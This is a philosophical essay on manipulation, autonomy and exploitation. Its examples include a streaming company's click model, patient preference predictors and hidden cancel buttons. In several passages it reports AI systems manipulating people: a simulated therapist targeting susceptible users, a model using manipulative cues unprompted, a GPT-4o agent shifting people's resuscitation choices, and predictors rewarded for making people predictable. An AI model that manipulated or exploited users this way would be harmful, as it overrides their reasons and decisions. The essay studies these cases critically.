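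### Good reasons used as causes

The model picked the argument for its predicted effect on the woman, though to her it looks like honest persuasion. She reads something true, sees why it matters and decides to stay. According to the philosopher Claudia Mills, manipulators are typically interested in reasons "not as logical justifiers but as causal levers". Mills also held that manipulators pass off bad reasons as good ones. Gorin (2014), in *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?*, sees a tension between these claims, because a manipulator who cares only about effects will use good reasons whenever they work better.

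Gorin argues that manipulation doesn't always bypass or subvert a person's rational capacities, such as the ability to revise beliefs logically and to weigh options by one's own values. He considers several meanings of "subvert" and gives a counterexample to each. One meaning is interfering with how someone thinks, as officials do when they frighten the public before proposing a security law. Gorin's counterexample is a doctor who doesn't want to give an expensive treatment to a ninety-year-old patient who insists on it. The doctor tells her that 10% of patients don't survive it, rather than that 90% do, and she turns it down. He manipulates her by exploiting a flaw already present in her reasoning, without interfering with how she thinks.

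"Subvert" could instead mean preventing people's reasoning from serving their own aims. Gorin offers a counterexample in which Jacques is convinced that life without God would not be worth living. His cousin James, who stands to inherit Jacques's money, presents him with the best arguments against God's existence. Jacques reflects on them and takes his own life. His reasoning was sound by his own standards, although one could reply that he was wrong about what makes life worth living and that James exploited his mistake.

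Gorin's last two cases involve no such mistake. In one, somebody who plans to lie to you in two months wins your trust by giving you sensible advice and sound arguments, but then has to leave the country and never tells the lie. In the other, a presidential candidate who cares only about global warming argues persuasively for popular policies just to get elected, and the policies happen to be right. Gorin thinks the people in both cases are manipulated, even though they respond well to good reasons.

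These cases make it hard to deny that someone can manipulate people with good reasons. But they don't show that choosing reasons for their effects is enough to make it manipulation, because both also involve a hidden purpose. You thought your adviser was being honest, and the voters presumably thought the candidate cared about the policies she defended. Radim Belohrad, who holds that manipulators always project intentions that differ from their real ones, could explain both cases without mentioning how anyone chose the arguments. The streaming company, by contrast, isn't preparing a lie, and the woman knows why it wants her to stay.

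People also often choose reasons for their effects without manipulating anyone. If a keen tennis player has never been moved by statistics about lung cancer, her doctor might tell her instead that smoking will slow her down on court. This seems fine, largely because the doctor would drop the argument if it were false or if the patient gave up tennis. In later work, Gorin describes manipulation as influence that deliberately fails to track reasons.

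This suggests testing whether the woman would still get the message if the company stopped charging returning customers more. If staff check the messages and remove any that are no longer true, she won't. If nobody checks, the click model will keep picking it for as long as people click on it. Today she would get the same true message either way, but without the checks it would be true only by luck.

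A true message may work for a reason other than the one it gives. Suppose a message about the price of rejoining cuts cancellations by eight percentage points both among customers who often leave and come back and among those who have never come back. The price of rejoining should matter much more to people who do rejoin. Equal effects would suggest that something else is keeping customers, perhaps a phrase like "lose your price", which makes leaving feel like a loss. The click model predicts equally well either way, so it gives the company no reason to look into this.

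The difference matters on the philosopher Massimo Renzo's account. He thinks manipulators interfere with people's efforts to respond to their reasons, so that people either fail to do what they have reason to do or do it for the wrong reason. If the price persuades the woman to stay, neither has happened, and it is hard to see how anyone has manipulated her. If the phrasing alarms her into staying, someone may have manipulated her, even though she had a good reason to stay.

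A company that relies on the forecast alone doesn't know which of these it is doing. Marcia Baron argues that someone can manipulate others by aiming to get them to do what he wants while being reckless about the means. By that standard, the company acts manipulatively when it doesn't check how the model selects the message, even if the woman stayed for a good reason. Gorin would go further and say that a person can act on good reasons and still be manipulated. His cases support this when the influencer has a hidden plan, but much less when the only complaint is how a model selected a true message.

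Good reasons can also mislead in combination. Suppose that ten facts bear on whether the woman should cancel, five on each side and all equally important. A model that is rewarded only when she stays will learn to send her the five that favour staying. Each message would be true and relevant, but together they would make the case for staying look much stronger than it is. Noggle's account covers this, because he counts intentionally leaving out relevant information as a way of leading someone astray. Carroll and colleagues give the example of telling someone about real, recent plane crashes to keep her from boarding a flight. The woman expects a company to argue its own side and can allow for that. She would have a stronger complaint if the messages came from an assistant she thought was neutral.

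Evaluators therefore can't find this kind of manipulation just by reading the messages. Akbulut and colleagues distinguish the harm done by a manipulative process from the harm of its outcome, and they measure the process by counting manipulative cues in a model's replies. The argument the system picked contains no such cues, so an evaluator would have to find out which other messages the system could have sent and why it sent this one.

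### When nobody intends it

Noggle thinks manipulators must intend to lead someone astray, and Susser and colleagues also require intention. But an engineer might tell a system only to reduce cancellations. The system then tries many layouts and messages and keeps those that work, including some we would call manipulative if a person had chosen them. If the system's model of customers is mechanistic, the system cannot intend to give the woman a false belief, because it doesn't represent beliefs.

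Philosophers disagree about whether a system without intentions can manipulate people. One could drop the requirement that manipulation be intentional, or keep it and conclude that such systems never manipulate anyone. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many people will probably dislike both answers. Some philosophers think that technology manipulates only in a looser sense, or that its influence is merely similar to manipulation. Others would trace the manipulation to designers who took too little care to prevent it.

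Carroll and colleagues look for substitutes that researchers could check. One is an incentive to influence people, which a system has if doing so would increase its reward in training. Researchers can find such incentives by drawing a diagram of what affects what and looking for a path that runs from the system's actions, through the person, to its reward. In the game with two squares, the timing of the rewards affects the player's preference, which affects her next choice, and that choice earns points for the adversary.

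An incentive to influence people isn't enough to make a system manipulative. The system may never learn to act on the incentive, and some such incentives are harmless. For example, a program that chooses the order of maths exercises needs an incentive to change what students believe in order to be useful.

Carroll and colleagues therefore add a functional notion of intent. A system intends a behaviour if we can understand the system as reasoning or planning about how the behaviour affects some objective. This makes no claim about whether the system has a mind. It separates systematic patterns from accidents, such as a harmful trick that a system finds once while trying actions at random. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) uses the same notion to interpret "purposefully" in a legal ban on manipulative techniques.

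There is no agreed way to measure this kind of intent. Carroll and colleagues discuss one proposal, which is to test whether a system would change its behaviour if its actions had different effects. Suppose players tended to avoid a square just after it had given a reward. An adversary trained against such players would presumably learn to time the rewards differently and still steer them to the same square. But an adversary that had already finished training might keep using tactics that no longer worked. The test could then detect intent in the training process but not in the program that people face.

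Later experiments weaken the claim that manipulation requires a human who intends it. The simulated therapist in Williams and colleagues' experiment singled out susceptible users without being asked to, and did so too selectively for this to be an accident. The model that Akbulut and colleagues tested had a hidden goal, but it used some manipulative cues without being instructed to.

Klenk's account is easier to apply to such systems, because it requires only an aim and a disregard for whether the method reveals reasons. Optimising a system for an outcome gives it something like an aim. It has something like disregard if nothing in its objective, or in how it selects actions, favours showing people their reasons. In *Manipulation, injustice, and technology*, Klenk (2022) considers whether technology itself can manipulate. Even if a program can't disregard reasons, the people who run it can,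 and an inspector could often tell whether they had by looking at what they rewarded it for and what they checked.

The company also can't claim for long that it lacked intent. Suppose that after a month the manager sees that the system has learned to send messages when customers are most tired. If he leaves it running because cancellations are down, he is choosing the same tactic as the manager who sends the late argument. Carroll and colleagues also stress that designers remain responsible for the safety of systems whose behaviour they can't foresee.

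### Whether the model itself is suspect

Mechanistic prediction isn't manipulation on any of these accounts, because a forecast influences nobody until someone acts on it. On Klenk's account, using the model to choose how to influence people is suspect in itself, because a model that doesn't represent anyone's reasons can't select a message for revealing one. The company can make up for this by letting the model choose only among messages that its staff have approved as true, relevant and informative. With that restriction, it wouldn't have sent the woman a message that gave her no reason to stay, however well the message worked. The timed rewards can't be fixed this way, because no schedule designed to make players prefer one square would teach them anything true about the squares.

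On the hidden-influence account, the problem is secrecy, so a mechanistic model is suspect only while people can't easily find out that it determines what they see. Openness might not help much in practice, since few customers would understand an explanation of how the click model works.

On the accounts of Sunstein, Noggle and those who emphasise pressure, only some uses of a model are manipulative. A model may help the company find the hour when the woman is least able to think, but a manager who guessed the hour from experience would be manipulating her just as much. These accounts also allow a company to use a mechanistic model to help people reflect, for instance by predicting when customers are alert enough to read a contract.

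The philosopher Shlomo Cohen seems to come closest to condemning mechanistic models themselves. He argues that seeing an influence as manipulation means seeing it as operating a person like a mechanism. But his claim is about how someone influences a person, and a mechanistic forecast can serve many kinds of influence. He also treats manipulation as a matter of degree that depends on features such as exploiting a weakness, lacking transparency, having unwanted effects or departing from what people would expect in the situation. The timed rewards have most of these features. The picked argument may have only one, a lack of transparency, since the woman can't see how the company chose it.

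## Whether respect for autonomy requires asking and telling

A forecast that nobody acts on can't manipulate the person it describes, and it is hard to see how it could make their choice any less their own, though it might seem to take something away from them. Suppose the click model predicts that the woman will leave the page without cancelling, and an engineer seals the forecast in an envelope and forgets about it. She then decides exactly as she would have if the forecast had never been made.

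The company could also use the forecast to hide the button, or stop asking customers what they want because it thinks it already knows. Accounts of autonomy differ mainly over what would be wrong with uses like these.

### What the accounts of autonomy imply

Harry Frankfurt pointed out in a 1971 essay that people have desires about their own desires. A smoker may want a cigarette and also want to be rid of the craving. The account of autonomy that grew out of this essay holds, roughly, that a person governs herself when the desire that moves her is one she wants to be moved by. The envelope doesn't affect whether the woman meets this condition, but some kinds of steering wouldn't either. If the company slowly gave her both a taste for the service and contentment with that taste, she would still count as autonomous on this account.

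Gerald Dworkin closed this gap by adding a condition he called procedural independence, which says that a person's endorsement counts only if manipulation and similar influences did not produce it. John Christman looks at how the desire formed and asks whether the person would have resisted that process if she had paid attention to it. The woman might well have objected to acquiring a habit through a thousand small experiments on the timing of her notifications.

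Relational accounts hold that autonomy also depends on a person's relationships and social standing. *The Right to One's Own Reasons* (Graff, 2025) uses a standard example from the philosopher Thomas Hill, in which a wife gladly puts her husband's wishes before her own because she grew up believing that she should. Her desires are fully consistent, yet many people doubt that she governs her own life. On a relational account, prediction could do harm even if nobody used it to steer people. If the woman's bank, clinic and employer all acted on forecasts, their no longer asking her anything could deprive her of her standing as someone whose decisions determine what happens to her, even if all her desires stayed the same.

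Graff proposes two conditions for autonomy that fit most of these accounts: a person can act for good reasons, and her decisions cohere with her longer-term commitments. His example is Alice, whose social media feed shows friends at parties and then an advertisement for concert tickets, because an algorithm has learned that people like her tend to click after such a sequence. Going to a concert may be a reasonable way to spend an evening. But if Alice had decided to spend her free evenings learning French, and the feed kept diverting her, her evenings would reflect her own plans less and less.

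This explains why the woman could complain about a true message. The company may give her a real reason to stay and still lead her, late at night, to abandon the decision she made in the spring to spend less. Graff thinks a platform acts wrongly if it predictably and avoidably puts people's autonomy at risk, even if no one intends it, much as a negligent housing company is at fault when its building collapses. He offers his examples as illustrations, not as evidence of how often this happens.

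### Forecasting someone who has given her word

Marušić and White (2018), in *How Can Beliefs Wrong?*, argue that what we believe about people can wrong them, even if we never act on it. In their example, a partner who has betrayed your trust says that it won't happen again. You could believe them, distrust them, or consider their character and situation and put the chance that it won't happen again at 60%. If you estimate the chance this way, you are treating what your partner said as one more fact about them, rather than believing or disbelieving them.

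It is puzzling how this could be a moral failing. If the evidence supports 60%, morality can hardly require you to believe something else, and if it doesn't, you have made an ordinary error of reasoning. Marušić and White answer that there are two legitimate ways to form a belief. You can weigh evidence about how reliable a speaker is, or you can accept what a rational person tells you unless you have a special reason for doubt, an idea they take from the philosopher Tyler Burge. Since both ways are legitimate, you can owe it to someone to take the second without having to believe anything against the evidence.

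They add the case of a woman who despises an ethnic group and thinks its members dishonest. She nevertheless relies on what one of them tells her, because she knows that lying would be against his interests. She gives his statement as much weight as it deserves, but there is still something wrong with how she regards him.

Suppose the woman tells the bank she will cancel the subscription herself this week. The click model gives a 15% chance that she will, so the bank cancels it for her. The bank has no particular reason to doubt her, but it relies on its forecast instead of what she said.

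One objection is that this approach exempts promises and testimony from the ordinary standards of evidence. *Against Strawsonian Epistemology* (Kornblith 2022) opposes the approach and examines the claim that basing such beliefs on evidence alienates us from one another. Marušić and White can reply that the entitlement they defend is only a default, which gives way if the partner has made the same promise three times before. But a model that accurately predicts how often people like the woman fail to do what they say gives us a reason to doubt nearly everyone. Unless some reasons for doubt are too general to count, the default would seldom apply.

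*When Beliefs Wrong* (Schroeder 2018) gives a narrower account, on which a belief wrongs someone only if it is false and diminishes them. An accurate forecast would then wrong nobody, even if it felt insulting. Marušić and White don't claim that every failure to believe someone is a wrong, or that it is always objectionable to look at people objectively. They treat being believed as only one example of what people can expect from others, along with being regarded with respect. But it is the example they develop most fully, and it doesn't carry over easily to the click model, which usually makes forecasts about customers who haven't told the company anything.

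The argument is most convincing when a person has spoken about something that is hers to decide. The bank may still use the 15% to plan, for instance by having a reminder ready for Thursday, but shouldn't use it to overrule her on Monday.

### Patients who cannot answer

Sometimes asking is impossible. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) describes S, a 26-year-old woman who has been in a vegetative state for six months after a cardiac arrest. She left no instructions, and her husband and parents disagree about whether she would want tube feeding to continue.

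Doctors in this position usually rely on a surrogate, often a relative, who should choose what the patient would have chosen. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* (2026) points out that this standard, called substituted judgement, combines the factual question of what the patient would have decided with the moral claim that the doctors ought to do it. *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (Sim, Quek and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that surrogates get patients' wishes wrong in about a third of cases.

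In 2014 the bioethicists Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a patient preference predictor to help them. Researchers would ask a large sample of the public what treatment they would want in various situations, and record their age, sex, religion and other characteristics. A statistical model would then use an unconscious patient's characteristics to estimate what that patient would want. Like the click model, this model is mechanistic.

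Many patients like the idea. In a survey by Wendler and colleagues, 54% wanted their family to receive such a prediction, 18% wanted doctors to follow it unless the family objected, and 7% wanted doctors to follow it regardless. Only 15% did not want anyone to use it. *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* reports interviews with 26 people who had made decisions for a patient, 21 of whom supported the idea. But they generally thought that surrogates, not the patient's preferences, should determine how the decision is made. Some also feared that hospitals would use predictions to deny people expensive care.

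### A correct answer without the patient's reasons

The philosopher Stephen John objects that a predictor may reach the right answer in the wrong way. Jane, for example, is an elderly and devout Catholic. Her age and religion both help predict which treatment she would want, but she regards only her religion as a reason for choosing one. John thinks that basing the decision partly on her age fails to respect her autonomy, because her age has no place in how she understands herself.

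Defenders of the predictor reply that it uses Jane's age as evidence of what she wants, not as a reason for giving it to her. They imagine a game show in which you win a million dollars if your spouse guesses your medical preferences right. You would presumably want your spouse to use any clue that helped, including ones you would never treat as reasons yourself. The reply is good, but the contestant has agreed to play and knows what the guesses are for. The example therefore supports using a predictor for patients who would have agreed to it, and it gives hospitals a reason to ask people whether they agree while they can still answer.

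Sharadin (2018), in *Patient preference predictors and the problem of naked statistical evidence*, raises a related problem from law. A blue bus hits a driver's car. One of two companies runs 99% of the city's blue buses, but a somewhat reliable witness says the bus belonged to the other. The figures seem to support a judgment against the larger company, but most American courts would refuse to give one on statistics alone, because they want some evidence about the particular bus.

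Sharadin then imagines that you have left written instructions refusing a certain kind of care, and the hospital gives it to you anyway. Nobody has proposed doing this. In his example, the hospital acts because 99.94% of people with your characteristics want the care, and it thinks you are more likely to have been wrong about your own preferences than to be an exception. You seem to have a complaint, but it can't be that the hospital has made you less likely to get what you want. Sharadin doesn't claim to have shown that the complaint is sound. He concludes only that anyone who objects to relying on bare statistics in court should also worry about relying on them in hospital.

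A simpler explanation of the complaint is that your instructions were a decision, but the hospital treated them as a report of your preferences, which it could check against better data. This also explains what is wrong with the bank cancelling the woman's subscription despite what she said. It doesn't cover S, who never decided anything about tube feeding and so had no decision for a prediction to override.

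*Artificial Intelligence to support ethical decision-making for incapacitated patients*, a survey of German physicians, suggests why doctors disagree about this. If autonomy means making one's own decisions, neither a predictor nor a surrogate does anything for an unconscious patient's autonomy. If it means living by one's own preferences, a more accurate predictor helps. The first meaning gives doctors a strong reason to ask a patient who can speak, but only the second can guide them with someone like S.

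### Personal predictors and what trials have found

Earp and colleagues tried to answer the objection about reasons by making the predictor personal. They would further train a large language model on a patient's own emails, health records, questionnaires and perhaps social media posts, ideally with permission given in advance. They call the result a "digital psychological twin". It could predict that S would want tube feeding even if most women like her would not.

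Some critics replied that a language model still wouldn't understand the patient's reasons. In *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (2026), Earp and colleagues answer that knowing whether a patient wants treatment is useful even if nobody knows why. They add that the model could point to reasons for people to assess. For instance, it might cite a 1990 email in which a man wrote that he would never want to be kept alive in the state his friend's father was in after a stroke.

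That example supports Marchegiani's (2026) argument in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*. She argues that if a patient's records contain such an email, the family should read the email itself, in context, and that if the records contain nothing relevant, the model will produce a plausible answer based at best on what other people want. The dilemma is strong but may not cover every case. A thousand small remarks about independence, pain and family might together reveal a good deal about someone, even if no single one would be worth showing to a doctor.

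In *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025), Georg Starke, Ralf Jox and colleagues used data on 1,811 people from a Swiss survey to predict whether each would want resuscitation if their heart stopped. One model used demographic facts, another used facts likely to be in medical records, and a third included more about personal preferences. All three predicted more accurately than the people's own partners, but even the best was right only 70.6% of the time. Starke and Jox had been among the critics who said that a predictor couldn't grasp a patient's reasons.

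Sim and colleagues asked 15 people in Singapore to train an agent based on GPT-4o to make resuscitation decisions for them in five imaginary situations. The agent and its user agreed on 65 of 75 decisions (86.7%). But Asia Research News' *Speaking for patients who cannot speak for themselves* reports that in about 12% of cases the agent disagreed with a person's first choice and the person then changed their mind to agree with it. If the 86.7% includes those cases, the agent matched people's first choices only about three-quarters of the time. One of the researchers, Kenny Choo, warned that someone might adopt the model's position and believe it was their own.

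Changing one's mind can also be a sign that the conversation helped. On Christman's account, it would matter whether the person would object, looking back, to how the agent changed their mind. The great advantage of using a predictor before someone falls ill is that they can be asked. Other bioethicists have suggested that the model draft a patient's written instructions and the patient correct them. The patient would then have made a decision, though it might not last. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* (2026) cites a review in which about 30% of patients changed their preferences about end-of-life care in ways that nobody could predict.

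### Hearing the forecast

A patient who reads a draft of her own instructions learns what the model predicts she will do, and can then do something else. So can the woman if the company tells her "you will cancel". Philosophers have drawn broad conclusions from this.

The physicist and neuroscientist Donald MacKay argued in 1960 that a forecast of someone's choice can't have the same authority for her as for an onlooker, even if her brain is fully deterministic. Suppose a scientist works out from the state of her brain that she will cancel. Believing the forecast would change her brain, so the calculation would no longer apply. The scientist could allow for this change and find a forecast that would be true if she believed it. But its truth would then depend partly on her believing it, so she would not be wrong to reject it. MacKay concluded that there is no forecast that she would be right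 to accept and wrong to reject.

*Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability* (Stefan Rummens and Stefaan Cuypers, 2010) distinguishes predictors outside the universe from predictors inside it. If the universe is deterministic, an outside observer could in principle predict everything that happens. A predictor inside the universe might not be able to, because its own forecasts affect what happens. Jenann Ismael illustrates this with a device built to do the opposite of whatever anyone predicts it will do. Such a device is easy to build. For example, a lamp with a sensor could switch on whenever the forecast was "off" and switch off whenever it was "on", so any forecast given to the lamp would be wrong, however intelligent the predictor.

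The lamp can defy a forecast, so the ability to do so is no evidence of free will or agency. Forecasts are worth hearing because a person, unlike the lamp, can learn something relevant to her decision from them, not because she can defy them. When the woman hears that she will probably leave without cancelling, she may realise that she has closed this page twice before and is about to do it again. She can then cancel, or decide that she wanted to stay all along. If she stays, the forecast comes true and she has lost nothing by hearing it.

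### Forecasts that survive being announced

A forecast can be correct even if many people react against it. Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani showed this for economic forecasts in 1954, and Herbert Simon showed it for election polls the same year. A forecaster who knows how people will react can allow for the reaction, provided that it changes smoothly with the forecast.

Suppose a streaming company tells customers how likely they are to cancel, and that customers dislike being predictable. If they hear a forecast of p, their chance of cancelling is

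0.9 − 0.6p

The company's first forecast is 0.9. The chance then falls to 0.9 − 0.54 = 0.36, and the forecast is badly wrong. Announcing 0.36 instead doesn't help, because the chance rises to 0.684. To be right, the company needs a forecast that equals the chance it produces:

p = 0.9 − 0.6p, so 1.6p = 0.9 and p = 0.5625

If the company tells 10,000 customers that their chance of cancelling is 56.25%, about 5,625 will cancel. No other announced figure would match the result. The company could also find this figure by announcing each group's cancellation rate to the next group, if new customers reacted as the earlier ones had. The rates would be 36%, 68.4%, 49.0%, 60.6% and so on, each 60% as far from 56.25% as the one before.

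The general argument can be shown on a graph with the forecast along the bottom and the resulting chance up the side, both from 0 to 1, and a diagonal line where the two are equal. At a forecast of 0 the chance can't be below the diagonal, and at a forecast of 1 it can't be above it, so an unbroken curve between those two points must meet the diagonal somewhere. For forecasts of several quantities at once, the same conclusion follows from a theorem by the mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer.

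A curve with a jump may never cross the diagonal. If a customer is certain to cancel when she hears that her chance of cancelling is below 50%, and certain to stay when she hears any other forecast, every announcement is wrong, as with Ismael's lamp. Grunberg, Modigliani and Simon therefore don't contradict the philosophers. Their result concerns shares and probabilities, and it leaves open what any one of the 10,000 customers will do.

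There may also be more than one correct forecast. Suppose customers follow the crowd, so that if the company announces a cancellation probability of p, each customer cancels with probability 3p² − 2p³. Forecasts of 0, 0.5 and 1 would then all be accurate, and by choosing which one to announce, the company determines whether none, about half or all of its customers cancel.

Accuracy therefore doesn't show that a forecast merely described people. Sharadin's *Personalized Patient Preference Predictors are Neither Technically Feasible nor Ethically Desirable* makes a similar objection to medical predictors. Rewarding a system only for accuracy doesn't favor reporting what people want over making them want something easier to predict. The system can't change what a patient wants once they are unconscious, but it could influence a patient who spends years talking to it beforehand or who signs instructions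 that it drafted.

### Whether people can resist a nudge they know about

Experiments with defaults suggest that telling people about an influence usually doesn't let them resist it, so disclosure may leave much of the problem unsolved. In *Warning: You Are About to Be Nudged*, George Loewenstein, Cindy Bryce and colleagues (2015) had people fill in hypothetical instructions for their care at the end of life. Some forms had prolonging life already selected, and others had comfort. The researchers told some people about the default before they chose, and told others afterwards and let them change their answers. The defaults still influenced what people chose.

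Hendrik Bruns and colleagues (2018), in *Can Nudges Be Transparent and Yet Effective?*, found much the same when people decided how much real money to give to climate protection. A default amount raised contributions. It made no significant difference whether the researchers told people that the default might influence them, what it was for, or both.

These results help those who defend nudges, since a default evidently doesn't need to be secret to work. They also suggest that disclosure may not protect people well. Someone who learns that a default may have swayed her still doesn't know how much, or what she would have chosen without it. Asking her what she wants may help her more. Mary Steffel, Elanor Williams and Ruth Pogacar found in *Ethically Deployed Defaults* (2016) that disclosure did little to weaken defaults, but getting people to spell out their own preferences did. A hospital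 that uses a model to draft patients' instructions should therefore ask patients what they want before showing them the draft.

None of these experiments disclosed a forecast about the individual, which people might take more personally. If the manager added "We are writing at half past eleven because you are usually too tired to argue by then" to his late message, the woman would probably be furious, and the message would stop working. If an influence fails once the person knows how it works, that is strong evidence that it depended on her not knowing. If it still works, that is much weaker evidence that it didn't. A default can survive disclosure because people agree with it, but also because they can't be bothered to change it or don't know how to correct for it.

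Disclosure thus exposes disrespect more reliably than it proves respect. It also has to come while the person can still use it. Suppose the bank wrote to the woman when she usually reads her messages, told her it expected her to put off cancelling again, and asked whether she wanted it to cancel for her. She could say yes, say no or explain about her sister's visits. The bank would then have to act on her answer, even if its forecast had been right every month since the spring.

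## Profiting from people's predictable errors

Unlike the bank, the streaming company earns more if the woman keeps putting off cancelling. Suppose she pays $12 a month for a service now worth $2 a month to her, and if she gives up tonight, she won't try again for three months. Giving up will cost her 3 × ($12 − $2) = $30. It will bring the company 3 × $12 = $36, assuming one more viewer costs it almost nothing.

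The click model predicts that moving the cancel button to the second page raises her chance of giving up from 70% to 85%. On average, that costs her 0.15 × $30 = $4.50 and earns the company 0.15 × $36 = $5.40. If a million customers like her open the page in a year, 150,000 more will give up. The company will take an extra $5.4 million, and its customers will lose $4.5 million. Hardly any of them could prove that moving the button made them give up, because 700,000 of the 850,000 who gave up would have done so anyway.

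The company gains more than its customers lose because the extra months of viewing are worth something to them, about 90 cents each on average. These figures leave out the time people spend looking for the button, without which moving it may seem mostly to transfer money and even to do a little good overall. If the search takes five minutes, it outweighs the 90 cents for anyone whose time is worth more than $10.80 an hour. Calo (2014) describes a similar loss in the law review article *Digital Market Manipulation*. Once people suspect that sellers are exploiting their habits, they spend time and money protecting themselves, for instance by comparing prices in different browsers.

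### Taking unfair advantage

The woman might have a complaint even if nobody had manipulated her. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* (2001), to exploit someone is to take unfair advantage of them, and a seller can do that openly. A seller who meets a thirsty hiker in the desert can charge her $1,000 for some water without tricking her, and she is better off for buying it. If she values her life at a million dollars, she gets 99.9% of the total benefit, so the unfairness can't be that the seller takes the larger share.

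The philosopher Alan Wertheimer compares the price with what the water would cost in a hypothetical competitive market, where neither side takes special advantage of the other's desperate situation or limited ability to decide. The hiker would pay far less in such a market. The subscription is a harder case, because streaming may cost $12 there too, but the woman wouldn't have bought three more months at that price. Wertheimer's test therefore has to cover whether the sale would have happened, as well as its price.

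The company could reply that she has only herself to blame, because she has been meaning to cancel since the spring. Matt Zwolinski, another philosopher, imagines someone stranded in the desert through her own bad planning, whose rescuer demands everything she owns. He thinks the rescuer exploits her because the terms are unfair, even though she is at fault for being stranded. But Zwolinski doesn't object to all profit from misfortune. A builder who charges the normal price to replace a house that an arsonist burned down exploits nobody. The company resembles the builder if it merely accepts payments from people who forget to cancel, but when it moves the button, it helps cause the failure it profits from.

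Some philosophers defend even very high prices. They argue that a deal can't be morally worse than no deal if both sides agree to it and benefit, it harms nobody else, and the seller was free not to trade. For example, people who sell generators at inflated prices after a hurricane help the victims more than people who stay at home, and nobody blames those who stay at home. Most theorists of exploitation doubt this argument. Even if it is sound, it doesn't help the company, because the extra months leave the woman $30 worse off than if they had stopped dealing with each other. Counting from the day she joined would justify too much. If her earlier television had been worth $100 more to her than she paid, she would still be $70 ahead, but by the same reasoning a shopkeeper who once sold her a coat at a bargain price could keep $30 of her change.

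Benjamin Ferguson adds that people exploit someone only if they believe that their gains wrong that person, or are negligent in failing to believe it. Managers who use the click model can easily avoid that belief, since they learn from it only that the second page brings in more money. They could still be negligent, because they know that most people who open a cancellation page are thinking of cancelling.

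### How a market finds errors

Hanson and Kysar (1999), in *Taking Behavioralism Seriously*, argue that competition forces companies to exploit consumers' biases, whether or not anyone intends to. They criticise other legal scholars for treating biases as fixed facts about consumers. They suggest predicting whether a survey's wording will sway respondents by considering who wrote it, since a psychologist hoping for an interesting result will have chosen wording that does. Likewise, even if most biases made consumers exaggerate a product's dangers, manufacturers would exploit the few that made consumers underestimate them. Companies that didn't would lose business, and the survivors would behave as if they had studied the psychology of bias.

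In the invented example, if a tenth of subscribers open the cancellation page each month, the extra $5.40 per visit comes to 54 cents per subscriber. A company that hides its button can therefore charge about 50 cents a month less than an honest rival and make the same profit, and people who compare prices will choose it. Competition passes the company's gain on to customers as a lower price, but those who have trouble cancelling still lose money, which subsidizes the service for those who don't.

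Testing speeds this up. In Deceptive Design's *Exploiting vulnerabilities in decision-making*, the designer Harry Brignull says that once a test shows that one design is more profitable than the others, a business will probably adopt it with little discussion, whether or not users understand what they are agreeing to.

Calo considers how a company could search its records directly for customers' errors. It would first model what a rational customer would do, then look through millions of transactions for departures from the model. He thinks the first step is probably infeasible, because a choice that is rational for one person may not be for another. A young investor, for example, can take risks that an older one should avoid. But the company can skip this step, look for unusual behaviour of any kind, and use whatever is profitable. If people paid more for silver jewellery after a power cut,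 a jeweller could profit from that without knowing why they did it or whether it was a mistake.

### Shared and personal biases

Sellers have long used biases that nearly everyone shares, such as the tendency to see $9.99 as closer to $9 than to $10. Brignull describes an experiment in which Dan Ariely offered students imaginary subscriptions to *The Economist*. Given two options, 68 out of 100 chose the web edition for $59 and 32 chose print and web together for $125. Another 100 students could also choose print alone for $125. None did, but 84 chose print and web together. If these had been real sales, adding an option that nobody chose would have raised revenue from $8,012 to $11,444.

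Such biases are stronger in some people than in others, so a page that exploits one customer's biases may have little effect on another. Calo cites work by Maurits Kaptein and colleagues on "persuasion profiling", in which a system learns what persuades each person. A company might then advertise a toothpaste as a best seller to a customer who follows the crowd, and tell another customer that supplies are limited.

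Suppose that half the streaming company's customers are more likely to give up cancelling when the button is on the second page, and the other half when the page lists the shows they will lose. Each screen makes people 25 percentage points more likely to give up in the group it works better on and five points more likely in the other. Showing everyone the same screen therefore raises the share who give up by 15 points, while a system that correctly predicts which screen works better on each customer, and shows them that one, raises it by 25.

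| | Same screen for everyone | Screen chosen for each person |
|---|---|---|
| Average gain to the company per customer | $5.40 | $9.00 |
| Average loss per customer | $4.50 | $7.50 |
| Extra people who give up, per million | 150,000 | 250,000 |
| Company's gain per million customers | $5.4 million | $9 million |
| Customers' loss per million | $4.5 million | $7.5 million |

The larger loss is one reason to worry more about personal biases. John Locke suggested another in the seventeenth century. He thought a merchant could fairly charge more for corn in a port close to famine, where everyone paid the higher price, but thought it unjust to charge the captain of a ship in distress £5,000 for an anchor that normally sold for £100. Calo's modern equivalent is a company that charges a woman more for flowers because it knows she has just had a fight with her spouse.

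When everyone sees the same cancellation page, careful customers give careless ones some protection by complaining, warning their friends and writing to newspapers. If the company tailors the page to each customer, the careful ones may see an ordinary cancel button and not understand why others are complaining.

Still, a rule that banned only personal targeting would leave the hidden button in place, along with $4.5 million of the loss. It might also prevent helpful changes, such as larger type for a customer with poor eyesight. Calo would have regulators and courts step in only where the interests of company and customer clearly diverge. They do on the cancellation page, where the company loses every dollar the woman saves.

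### The seller's defence

Advertisers have always appealed to vanity, fear and impulse, and shops put sweets beside the till. A law against profiting from any bias would ban much ordinary selling, which is a good reason to be cautious about laws but doesn't justify the hidden button. Advertisers try to persuade people to buy something, whereas the woman has already decided to leave and the company is getting in her way.

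Another defence relies on reputation. Mises Wire, a free-market site, cites the economist Oliver Williamson's work on how people in markets protect themselves from opportunism through contracts, reputation and similar practices. A company known for trapping its customers might struggle to attract new ones. But reputation protects customers only if they notice what the company is doing and care enough to act.

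The company could also say that she consented when she accepted its terms. Calo thinks that companies' privacy policies were already general enough in 2014 to allow most of these practices, and that few customers would find out about the practices. But by accepting such a policy, she hardly agrees to let the company use her earlier attempts to cancel in order to block the next one.

The best defence is that nobody has shown she is making an error. Perhaps she opened the page in a bad mood and will be glad tomorrow that she still has the service. Suppose this applies to 30,000 of the extra 150,000 people who give up, and that the service is worth $15 a month to them. Each of them gains $9 by staying for three months, which adds up to $270,000, while the other 120,000 lose $3.6 million in total.

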